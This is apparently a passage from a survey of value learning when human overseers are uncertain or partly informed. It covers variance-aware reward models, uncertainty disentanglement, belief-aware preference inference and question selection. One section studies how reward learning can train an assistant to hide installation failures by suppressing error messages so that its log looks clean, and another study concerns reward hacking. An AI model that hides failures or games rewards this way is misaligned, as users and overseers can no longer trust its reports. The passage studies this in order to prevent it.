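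Standard methods hold the rationality parameter β fixed, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets it depend on the context, so that annotators can be reliable on some questions and not on others. The method alternates between fitting β and fitting the scores, then derives confidence bounds for the scores. Separating β from the scores is hard because the noisy-choice formula contains only the product of β and the score gap. A 60% preference could mean that the options are nearly equal (a gap of 0.4 with β at 1) or that one is much better and annotators can hardly tell (a gap of 2 with β at 0.2). Deciding between these explanations requires assumptions about how β and the scores vary across questions.

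A mean-and-variance reward model has a similar problem. It gives each answer an average value r and a standard deviation s, and treats every judgement as a random draw from a bell curve with these parameters. The chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In principle, the model can now record a large difference in value that annotators perceive very unreliably.

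But comparisons alone do not determine the scale of s. Averages of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 92% preference for A, and so do averages of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves all preferences unchanged. The problem is worst for an even split, because the two averages must then be equal and Φ(0) is 0.5 whatever the variance, so the pair alone gives no information about s.

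The paper's remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for each single answer, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These anchor labels correspond to two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and +1, if 84% of judgements place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so s is 1 and r is 0. If the shares for another answer are 69% and 31%, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 2 and r is again 0. A direct comparison of the two answers would split evenly, but the anchor labels show that opinions about the second answer vary twice as much.

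With anchor labels from people, indifference between two painkillers would produce equal averages and little spread. An unreadable scan would probably produce a wide spread, but so would ten patients with firm and opposite views about knee surgery. The method therefore cannot distinguish ignorance from disagreement. It can also miss a risk that everyone has already taken into account. If every doctor estimates that the operation is worth 2 on average, their valuations agree and s is small, although the patient may gain or lose 10.

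In the experiments, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model, not from people. The model scored each answer, and the researchers set the two thresholds from the distribution of these scores. Since each answer got only one score, some of the fitted variance may reflect the network's failure to predict the scorer, which would be learner ignorance again.

The method still improved results in many settings. The researchers trained on four datasets with split votes, three with 8,000 to 20,000 comparisons and one with about 40,000. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the smallest dataset, the standard model chose the better answer in 71.7% of RewardBench pairs when trained on soft labels and 75.9% when trained on majority labels. A mean-and-variance model reached 73.2% without anchors and 82.1% with anchors from an existing reward model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P,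 the anchored model did worse than the standard one for the same dataset, scoring 56.3% against 59.3%.

The researchers also used the variance to choose among candidate answers. Ranking candidates by a low quantile, such as r − s, gave better answers than ranking them by r, as judged by a separate, larger reward model. The two answers in the example above would score −1 and −2, so the one that people agree about ranks higher. That seems sensible when the spread comes from ignorance, but when it comes from different tastes, this ranking favours bland answers.

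### Discounting rewards with both estimates

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines a learner estimate and an overseer estimate in one rule. The learner keeps several estimates of each action's long-run value. Let μ be their average, σ_m their standard deviation, and σ_h the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings. The learner then chooses actions by the score

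J = μ / (1 + λ(a·σ_m + b·σ_h)),

where λ sets the overall caution, and a and b weight the two sources. With λ at 5 and both weights at 0.5, an action worth 4 on average scores only 0.67 if the annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the learner's own estimates agree.

The main test used a six-by-six grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. A trap square gave an observed reward of 4, but visiting it was bad under the true objective, which the learner never saw. Three simulated annotators rated the actions. One stayed close to the true values, one rated the trap as moderately attractive, and one rated it erratically. Singha trained each version in ten independent runs of 500 episodes and counted visits to the trap.

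| Uncertainty estimates | Used to discount rewards? | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16.2 |
| Learner and annotators | No | 13.5 |
| Annotators only | Yes | 9 |
| Learner only | Yes | 4 |
| Learner and annotators | Yes | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty without acting on it achieved little. Each estimate caught some trap visits that the other missed. On a larger grid with two traps, the full method reduced visits from 111 to 14.

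However, the design favours the method because Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about the trap. If all three had found it equally attractive, σ_h would have been zero there. The learner avoided the trap and its true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, but the return was still negative.

Singha proves that the formula's score behaves well when μ is positive, but when μ is negative, the division raises the score instead of lowering it. Under the settings above, an action with an estimated value of −4 and high annotator disagreement would score −0.67 and rank above an action certain to be worth −2. The score also merges the two estimates, so it can make the learner avoid an action but cannot help it decide whether to ask the overseer or look for new facts.

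### Do the two estimates stay separate?

A learner that responds differently to the two kinds of ignorance needs an estimate of each that doesn't change with the other. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) test for this by changing one cause of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment, they train classifiers on 1% to 100% of the data. Less data should raise the epistemic estimate without changing the aleatoric one. In the other, they shuffle 0% to 100% of the labels, which should raise the aleatoric estimate without changing the epistemic one.

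Their summary measure averages four errors, one for each pairing of an estimate with a cause of lost accuracy. Each estimate should correlate perfectly with the loss from its own cause and not at all with the loss from the other. A perfect method scores 0. A method that gave total uncertainty as both estimates would score about 0.5, since it would correlate equally well with both losses.

Across two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain signals, no method fully separated the two kinds of ignorance. The entropy formula had average errors of 0.36 to 0.46, compared with 0.51 to 0.73 for a method that predicts a mean and a variance for each raw output. That method resembles an ensemble of mean-and-variance reward models. With the entropy formula, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as training data increased, even though the labels were no noisier.

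Results were better for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its epistemic estimate responded to the amount of data and hardly at all to label noise. Its aleatoric estimate still failed, as it correlated at 0.95 with the loss of accuracy from having less data.

They also tried an ensemble of three image networks that started from the same pretrained weights. After fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, its error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch, so its two estimates were no more useful than reporting total uncertainty for both. The epistemic estimates were also very small overall. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so they may well have the same problem, although this test covered only images.

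The entropy formula itself causes part of the trouble. Its aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to at most one bit for a yes-or-no question, so a large aleatoric part leaves little room for an epistemic one. A learner that has no idea what share of doctors would put a cast on a certain bone might consider every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its total uncertainty is then one bit, and the average entropy across the possible shares, which the formula counts as aleatoric, is 0.72 bits. The formula therefore attributes 72% of the uncertainty to disagreement among the doctors, even though the learner doesn't know how much they disagree.

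When the aleatoric part reaches its maximum, the epistemic part has to be zero. In the shuffling experiment, the epistemic estimate from the entropy formula fell when all the labels were random. The same can happen in an untrained reward-model ensemble. If every model starts with nearly equal scores for all answers, each predicts a 50% preference, and the formula attributes all the ignorance to the overseer.

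De Jong and colleagues point out that the two estimates can be correlated even when both are accurate, though earlier work treated correlation as a fault. Unusual cases may also be the ones that people find ambiguous, and then accurate estimates should rise together. However, de Jong and colleagues test methods using averages over whole datasets, so a method that passed might still fail on an individual case.

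### Reading the difference from a model's activations

The estimates so far use a model's outputs, but *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's internals to separate the two kinds of ignorance. A model that is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is right. Even a perfect model would be uncertain after "Vänern is", because many continuations are fine.

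The researchers used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth so that they could label such cases without human help. They counted a small model's uncertainty about the next word as epistemic when the large model was confident, and as roughly aleatoric when the large model was also uncertain. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the large model. They also trained separate probes on narrow ranges of the small model's uncertainty, to keep the probes from relying only on how uncertain that model was.

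With models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe ranked a random knowable case above a random unknowable one more than 90% of the time on new Wikipedia articles. A probe trained on Wikipedia did so more than 80% of the time on other kinds of text, such as computer code.

A second method needed no training. The researchers inserted one of the small model's own candidate answers into the prompt and repeated the question. The model should tend to copy the answer if it lacked knowledge, but remain undecided if the phrase was open-ended. The method resembles the later pair-prediction test by Johnson and colleagues. It worked better than chance but less well than the probe.

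The labels class a case as roughly aleatoric when neither model knows the fact, even if any local resident does. The probe therefore detects what a larger model knows, not what an overseer knows. Adapting it to value learning would require labels that show whether the overseers were confident and right. Gorbett and colleagues also read activations in their 2026 work on shared errors, but they did not sort uncertainty into knowable and unknowable.

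### Expert disagreement about safety research

TASTE allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of ignorance on the question of which of two AI safety research proposals is better, which has no answer key. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

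Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement among judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues built their test from confident post-discussion judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other experts match the labels on these 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

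A model can match more than 77% of the labels, even though two experts agree only 77% of the time. Assume that the researcher who supplied a label judges like any other expert. If all experts agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a model that always predicts the more common view will match 77% of the labels. If the experts instead split 87% to 13% on every pair, two of them will still agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), but the same model will match 87% of the labels. Other patterns of agreement give a figure between 77% and 87%. Under this assumption, learner ignorance accounts for 17 to 27 points of the best model's shortfall, and differences between the experts account for the other 13 to 23.

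These figures apply only to pairs that an expert felt sure about. This filter removes most of the cases where overseers did not know, and agreement on the unfiltered judgements suggests that there were many such cases.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one expert had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A careful second reading could correct the misreadings, and an experiment could settle many of the differing expectations, but neither would resolve the disagreements about value.

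More time might also have helped. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter also thought that the best model had used too little reasoning and should have had web search, so both figures may be too low.

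## Inferring values from an overseer who is uncertain

A learner that can tell its overseer is unsure still has to infer values from that person's choices. The noisy-choice formula can mislead it, because the formula treats mistakes as random, whereas people who lack a fact or have never tried an option tend to err in the same direction each time. More data then only makes the learner more confident in the wrong values. To avoid this, the learner needs a model of how people choose when their knowledge is incomplete. It can then look for the values that, together with the person's ignorance, best explain their choices.

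### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A doctor who keeps prescribing a drug may think that its benefits outweigh a side effect, or may never have heard of the side effect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer what a person wants and what the person believes at the same time. Their model describes a person by their preferences, their beliefs about the world, the noise in their choices, how steeply they discount later rewards, and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then applies Bayes' rule:

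P(description | actions) ∝ P(actions | description) × P(description).

The model uses the noisy-choice formula to calculate how probable the actions are under a description, but it bases the value of each option on the person's own beliefs, which may be false.

In one example, someone looking for lunch takes a long route past a noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. A shorter route would have passed a donut shop. The noodle shop is closed, and the learner does not know whether the person knew this. Perhaps the person took the long way to avoid being tempted by donuts, or perhaps they wanted noodles and found the shop closed.

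A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that the person prefers either noodles or the cafe, and either thinks the noodle shop is open or knows it is closed. All four combinations are equally likely at first. A noodle lover who thinks the shop is open takes the long route 90% of the time, and everyone else takes it 10% of the time. Once the learner sees the long route, the probability of a noodle lover with a false belief is

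0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 75%.

Adding the probability that the person loves noodles and knew the shop was closed brings the total probability that they love noodles to 83%, even though they ate at the cafe. A learner that assumed everyone knows the opening hours would stay at 50%, because under that assumption both kinds of person are equally likely to take this route.

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement. They asked 40 people to explain the walk to the cafe, and the three most common explanations were also the three that the model rated highest. In another test, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, after a detour that avoided the donut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe, since the donut visits looked like lapses. Of the human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the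 cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. That margin includes an even split, so the test is weak evidence that people favour the cafe explanation, but it does show that many people don't simply count visits. Neither test could check the inferred preferences against the truth, because the walkers were fictional.

A small number of observed actions often fits several combinations of belief and preference equally well. The model then outputs a probability for each combination, and further observations may narrow them down. If the person sets out for the noodle shop again after seeing the locked door, a false belief about the opening hours is no longer a good explanation.

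### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

In that example, the learner only watched. When a system learns from ratings, its behaviour also affects what the overseer sees, and training can favour behaviour that leaves the overseer with a false impression. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. The overseer sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. The reward model is trained as if the overseer had seen everything. The researchers prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the best behaviour according to the reward model is whatever looks best to the overseer. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.)

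Their main example is an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user. The assistant can skip a difficult package, try to install it normally, or try with error messages switched off. If the log doesn't mention the package, the user cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A user who sees an empty log and assigns probability p to a hidden failure values the outcome at −6p. For a trusting user with p at 10%, that is −0.6, so hiding a failure looks much better than showing it. Hiding looks worse only when p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. In simulations of this task, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

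More suspicion does not always help. If p is 90%, an empty log appears to be worth −5.4 even when the assistant was right to skip the package. In one simulated setting, training then taught the assistant to attempt the installation although skipping was best. In a second task, distrustful users led the assistant to print long logs that they did not want to read, because the logs proved that the work had been done.

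Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the system's behaviour looks better because the overseer overestimates it more than they would the best behaviour. They call the second overjustification, where the system corrects an underestimate but lowers its true performance in doing so. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best.

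### Crediting feedback to what the overseer believed

If the learner knows what the overseer believed happened, it can interpret the feedback as a judgment of that event. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the camera angle made the evaluators think it had grasped the ball, so they rated it highly. A learner that knows about this mistake can conclude that people like grasping, but should not conclude that they like a hand in front of a ball.

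The earlier work by Lang and colleagues required a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features that people care about. Each feature has a weight, and

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight),

rating = sum of (strength the overseer believes it has × its weight).

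The learner solves the second equation for the weights and puts them into the first.

Their simplest example concerns a child who rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. One story has a non-linearity of 1 and a moral content of 1, and the child rates it 1. Another has a non-linearity of 3 and a moral content of 2, and the child rates it 4. If n is the weight on non-linearity and m is the weight on moral content, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n is 2 and m is −1. The other two stories each have one unit of moral content, plus one unit of rule-breaking in the first and one unit of scariness in the second. Their ratings of −3 and 0 give weights of −2 for rule-breaking and +1 for scariness. The four ratings are enough to predict how much the child would like any other story described by these features.

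In an example about mistaken beliefs, an evaluator rates blocks of computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but contains a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose that validity is worth 2 and a flaw −5, so the evaluator gives this block a 2. A standard learner that detects the flaw and has already inferred the value of validity from other blocks would conclude that flaws are harmless, since 2 − 2 = 0. A learner with the right belief model would avoid this mistake, because it would treat the rating as no evidence about a flaw the evaluator missed. But it still couldn't determine how bad a flaw is, and even a positive weight would fit the ratings.

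One block in which the evaluator does notice a flaw fixes this. The evaluator rates it 2 − 5 = −3, so the belief-aware learner infers the correct weight of −5. The standard learner has two blocks with the same features but ratings of 2 and −3, so its best fit is a weight of −2.5, half the true penalty.

Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the feature strengths of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature strengths that the overseer believed they saw. This requires the overseer to notice every kind of relevant flaw at least some of the time, which is much weaker than requiring them never to miss one. But if doctors have never heard of a side effect, their ratings don't reflect it, and even with a perfect model of their beliefs, the AI cannot infer how much they would mind it.

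Ambiguity can also remain when the overseer never sees a difference between two outcomes. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. Suppose the user considers both cases equally likely. Then a value of 5 for each outcome fits the ratings as well as 100 for success with error messages off and −90 for success with them on. A system trained on the second pair would have a strong reason to hide errors.

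Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on four versions of their two tasks, using a simulated overseer whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Belief-aware learning found the best behaviour in three versions and failed in the fourth because of the kind of ambiguity just described. Standard training found the best behaviour in none. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there was no ambiguity to begin with.

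In practice, nobody has an exact list of what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They propose to build one from a large AI model. The engineer would prompt the model to read each case like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it, and train a simple scoring layer to match the human ratings. The engineer would then apply that layer to the full model's reading of the full case. The paper does not test this proposal, and nobody knows yet whether a prompt makes a model's internal representations, and not only its answers, resemble an evaluator's understanding.

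A simpler version applies when the overseer lacks information but would understand it. During training, the reward model receives only what the overseer saw, and it receives the full record later. This method changes the reward model's input, whereas Liang and colleagues, whose chatbots advised shoppers, changed what the raters saw before rating.

Overseers can also be wrong about the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An overseer who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car that learns this preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In the paper's simplest model, a risky move leads to a choice between a win and an equally large loss, while a safe move is worth nothing.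 The risky move is better only if the system then chooses correctly more than half the time. An experiment with people confirmed that their beliefs about a system's abilities affect the preferences they give, and that simple interventions can shift those beliefs. So if an overseer prefers the longer road only because they doubt the car's driving, the car may wrongly infer that they dislike speed.

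### A person who is still finding out what they like

Correcting for false beliefs works only if the person has preferences to recover. In the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, the person has to discover theirs by trying things. A bandit is a problem with several options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In each round, the person suggests an option, and a robot carries out either that option or another. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot never sees it and has to infer the rewards from the person's suggestions.

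If the person already knew what they wanted and chose it more often than anything else, the robot could carry out their most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that the total loss from wrong choices would then stay finite, no matter how long the process continued.

When the person is still learning, as in the desk example, the same rule can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose a patient's old painkiller works on 50% of days and a new one would work on 80%, but the new one happens to fail the first few times. The patient goes back to the old one and keeps asking for it, so the robot never offers the new one again. From then on, the patient loses three good days in every ten, on average.

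A robot can avoid this if the person usually favours whatever has worked best for them so far. The robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent suggestion. The repeated trials correct for early bad luck, and the average loss per round approaches zero.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots by trial and error to help simulated people. In one version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act. The robot learned to try the options fairly evenly at first, so that the person could find out what each was like. It then let the person choose, watched which option they picked, and chose that option itself for the remaining rounds. Robots trained to help someone who already knew what they wanted skipped the first stage. Letting the person act is useful here because it gives the robot information,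 whether or not the person would choose better than the robot.

A person who chooses badly alone can still be very easy to help. Under the win-stay-lose-shift rule, people repeat an option after a success and switch to another at random after a failure. On its own the rule performs poorly, because even the best option sometimes fails and the person leaves it each time. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, a robot that knows the rule can tell exactly what the last reward was from the person's next suggestion. In theory, the robot can therefore do as well as the best possible strategy for someone who sees the rewards. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the person and robot together lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted strategy lost 3.2.

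A robot can help more when the person's choices reveal more about their experience. Across twelve simulated strategies, losses with a robot's help tended to be smaller when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

The robot also needs the right model of how the person learns. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

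| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person knows what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

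In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the fact that the person was still learning did more harm than good. Even a robot with the right model slightly hurt the nearly optimal person, which the researchers attribute to imperfect training. A related test measured how well a robot could infer the rewards from five choices. When the robot treated someone from the first row as already knowing what they wanted, its estimate was worse than the uniform guess it had started with.

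A rough model of learning may be better than none. The robot trained for the first row's strategy also helped people who used any of the next three, but the robot trained for the nearly optimal strategy made things worse for almost everyone. All of these people were simulated and followed simple rules, so the results don't show which model would suit real patients. The approach also depends on being able to try things more than once. A patient can compare painkillers over several weeks but can't try out an irreversible operation.

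### What uncertain decisions reveal about values

Some overseers know their own values but are unsure of the facts. An emergency room doctor may know exactly how bad it is to miss a heart attack but not whether the patient is having one. This kind of ignorance can make the doctor's values easier to learn, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*.

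They study yes-or-no decisions in which one answer is right but the overseer cannot always tell which. Only the relative cost of the two possible errors matters, so one number is enough to describe the overseer's values. Let c be the cost of treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat one who is. If the evidence gives a probability q of a heart attack, the expected costs are

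treating: c × (1 − q),

not treating: (1 − c) × q.

Treating is at least as good when (1 − c)q ≥ c(1 − q), which simplifies to

q ≥ c.

The doctor's threshold therefore equals the cost parameter, c. A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack has a c of 0.1, and regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The same calculation applies to the operation that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Operating in error loses 10 and wrongly declining forgoes a gain of 10, so c is 10/20, or 0.5, and the doctor operates. Another doctor might weigh lasting harm more heavily and value the bad outcome at −20. For this doctor c is 20/30, or 0.67, which is above 0.6, so the doctor declines. Both doctors would operate if success were certain and decline if failure were certain, so only uncertain cases show the difference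 in their values.

Laidlaw and Russell make the same point with the example of a government deciding whom to quarantine during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about the government's values. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test shows how the government weighs public health against freedom of movement.

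To estimate c, the learner looks for the probability at which the decisions switch from "no" to "yes". With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value if the number of observed decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε),

where p_c measures how densely the cases lie around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. Estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes ln(40)/0.05, or 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

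If the right answer is always obvious, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough. For any method of estimating c, there is some true value that it will miss by at least ε at least half of the time, no matter how much data it has. This suggests asking the overseer about borderline cases.

The result also covers some doctors who use the evidence imperfectly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the learner knows this, it can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone, and the same bound applies. If it doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it needs a further technical assumption and more data. The required number of decisions then grows with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. If the learner knows only that the doctor's decisions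 are nearly as good as the best possible ones, and not what form the mistakes take, it cannot determine c even from unlimited data.

The method also requires the learner to know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor wants to treat patients whose risk is at least 10%, but overestimates risk and judges a true 5% to be 10%. The doctor then treats patients whose true risk is 5% or more, and the learner infers that c is 0.05. This would mean that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the real figure is nine. To correct this, the learner would also need to model the doctor's beliefs, and the decisions alone may not show whether the doctor has a low threshold or overestimates risk. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise expected cost, although they acknowledge that real decisions under risk often depart from this.

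### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The doctor who overestimates risk is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a set of values and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They prove that any values are compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the values and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since the result holds even if the learner can predict every action.

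In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and has to decide whether to stay in against Bob. If she wants money, she stays in because she thinks her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may also stay in, because his confidence makes her think his hand is better. Her decision is consistent with either goal, depending on what she believes about the cards.

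Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd: the person has no values and acts by a fixed program, values nothing except doing exactly what they do, or values the opposite of what they do and always chooses the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has an about equally simple counterpart in which both the values and the planner are reversed.

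A sensible account of human error, by contrast, is long, because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. The evidence for this part of the argument is examples and past failures rather than a proof. But the mirror image alone shows that simplicity is not enough, because simplicity gives no reason to prefer a person's values over their exact opposite.

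They conclude that a learner needs some assumption about values or reasoning that it cannot get from behaviour. All of the methods above rely on such assumptions.

| Method | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | People tend to choose what they believe is best, and their mistakes come from a short list |
| Lang and Forré | Ratings go up with believed value, and the learner has an adequate model of what the overseer notices |
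| Chan and colleagues | People respond to good experiences in a way that the robot knows |
| Laidlaw and Russell | A right decision is always better than a wrong one, and the overseer uses the evidence in a way that the learner can describe |

The assumptions that exclude the mirror image are easy to accept. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift makes the same choices as a person who hates good outcomes and repeats an option only after it makes them miserable. Few people would object if a robot ruled out the second description in advance. Similarly, hardly anyone doubts that doctors would rather treat people having heart attacks than healthy people.

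Assumptions that separate two reasonable explanations are much harder to justify. A doctor who treats patients at a low probability of heart attack may fear missing one or may overestimate the risk, and both are common. The first doctor may want an assistant that treats just as readily, while the second may want to be told the correct probability. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, which suggests that people share assumptions a machine could use. But they also cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, and that one person's judgement can change when someone argues for the other side.

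The learner could address this by asking the doctor how likely a heart attack seemed. If the doctor answers 10% and the rate in the records is 5%, the learner can attribute the early treatment to a mistaken belief. But an answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, so this works only if the learner assumes that doctors know their own beliefs and report them honestly.

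## Choosing questions the overseer can answer

If a learner chooses the questions whose answers it can least predict, it will often choose questions that the overseer cannot answer either.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. At first, it considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's favourite. To rule out half of the range, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would be very useful if the user could tell the two speeds apart, but a real user has to guess.

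### Why volume removal favours identical options

The robot follows volume removal, a popular method at the time. Each answer takes weight away from the candidate values that made it unlikely, and the method picks the question that should remove the most weight. Suppose there are two options, and p̄ is the probability that the overseer picks the first, averaged over all the candidate values. The expected removal is then

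p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

This is also the squared-error measure of total uncertainty, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p̄ is 0.5. Two identical options reach that maximum, because the overseer picks each half of the time regardless of what they want. Bıyık and colleagues prove the same for any number of options. By this measure, no question is better than one that offers the same option several times, even though the answer teaches the learner nothing. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's good results in practice to the search for questions, which usually gets stuck on some other question first.

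### Information gain

Information gain is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about what the overseer wants. With w for the overseer's values and a for the answer,

information gain = H(w) − average of H(w | a).

The uncertainty about w and a together is the same whichever of them the learner finds out first, so

H(a) + average of H(w | a) = H(w) + average of H(a | w).

Rearranging gives

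information gain = H(a) − average of H(a | w).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the overseer's uncertainty in giving it, averaged over the values they might have. The difference is the epistemic part of the entropy formula, applied to an answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named the rule "Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement" because the rule selects questions on which the candidate hypotheses disagree most.

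If the robot offers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second and the user can only guess, the learner cannot predict the answer, so the first term is 1 bit. The user's choice is random whatever speed they prefer, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose the robot offers 2 or 8 metres per second, and the user is always sure which is closer to their favourite speed. The learner still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer but the user has none, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

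Less extreme assumptions give the same ranking. If an option loses one point of value for each metre per second away from the user's favourite, and β is 1 in the noisy-choice formula, the first question yields about 0.007 bits and the second about 0.76.

The second term is only as accurate as the learner's model of the overseer, a limit that Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. In the noisy-choice model, a question is hard only if the options are close in value. That fits the two speeds but not the scan that no doctor can read. With the scan, one of the two treatments may be far better, so the formula predicts a confident, correct answer and a gain of almost 1 bit, even though the doctor is guessing. A learner that started at even odds and assumed that the doctor is right 90% of the time would then become 90% sure of the doctor's guess. To avoid this, the learner needs evidence of how well overseers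 answer this kind of question, such as repeated labels.

### When to stop asking

Questions take up the overseer's time and patience, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every available question. They prove that no series of further questions would be worth asking either. Because answers overlap, a series never yields more information than the sum of what each question would yield alone, so its total penalty would also exceed its total gain.

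Suppose a learner asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits of information, and it considers the two possible answers equally likely. If the overseer answers correctly 70% of the time, the expected gain is about 0.12 bits, so the learner asks. At 65% accuracy, the gain falls to about 0.07 bits, and the learner doesn't ask.

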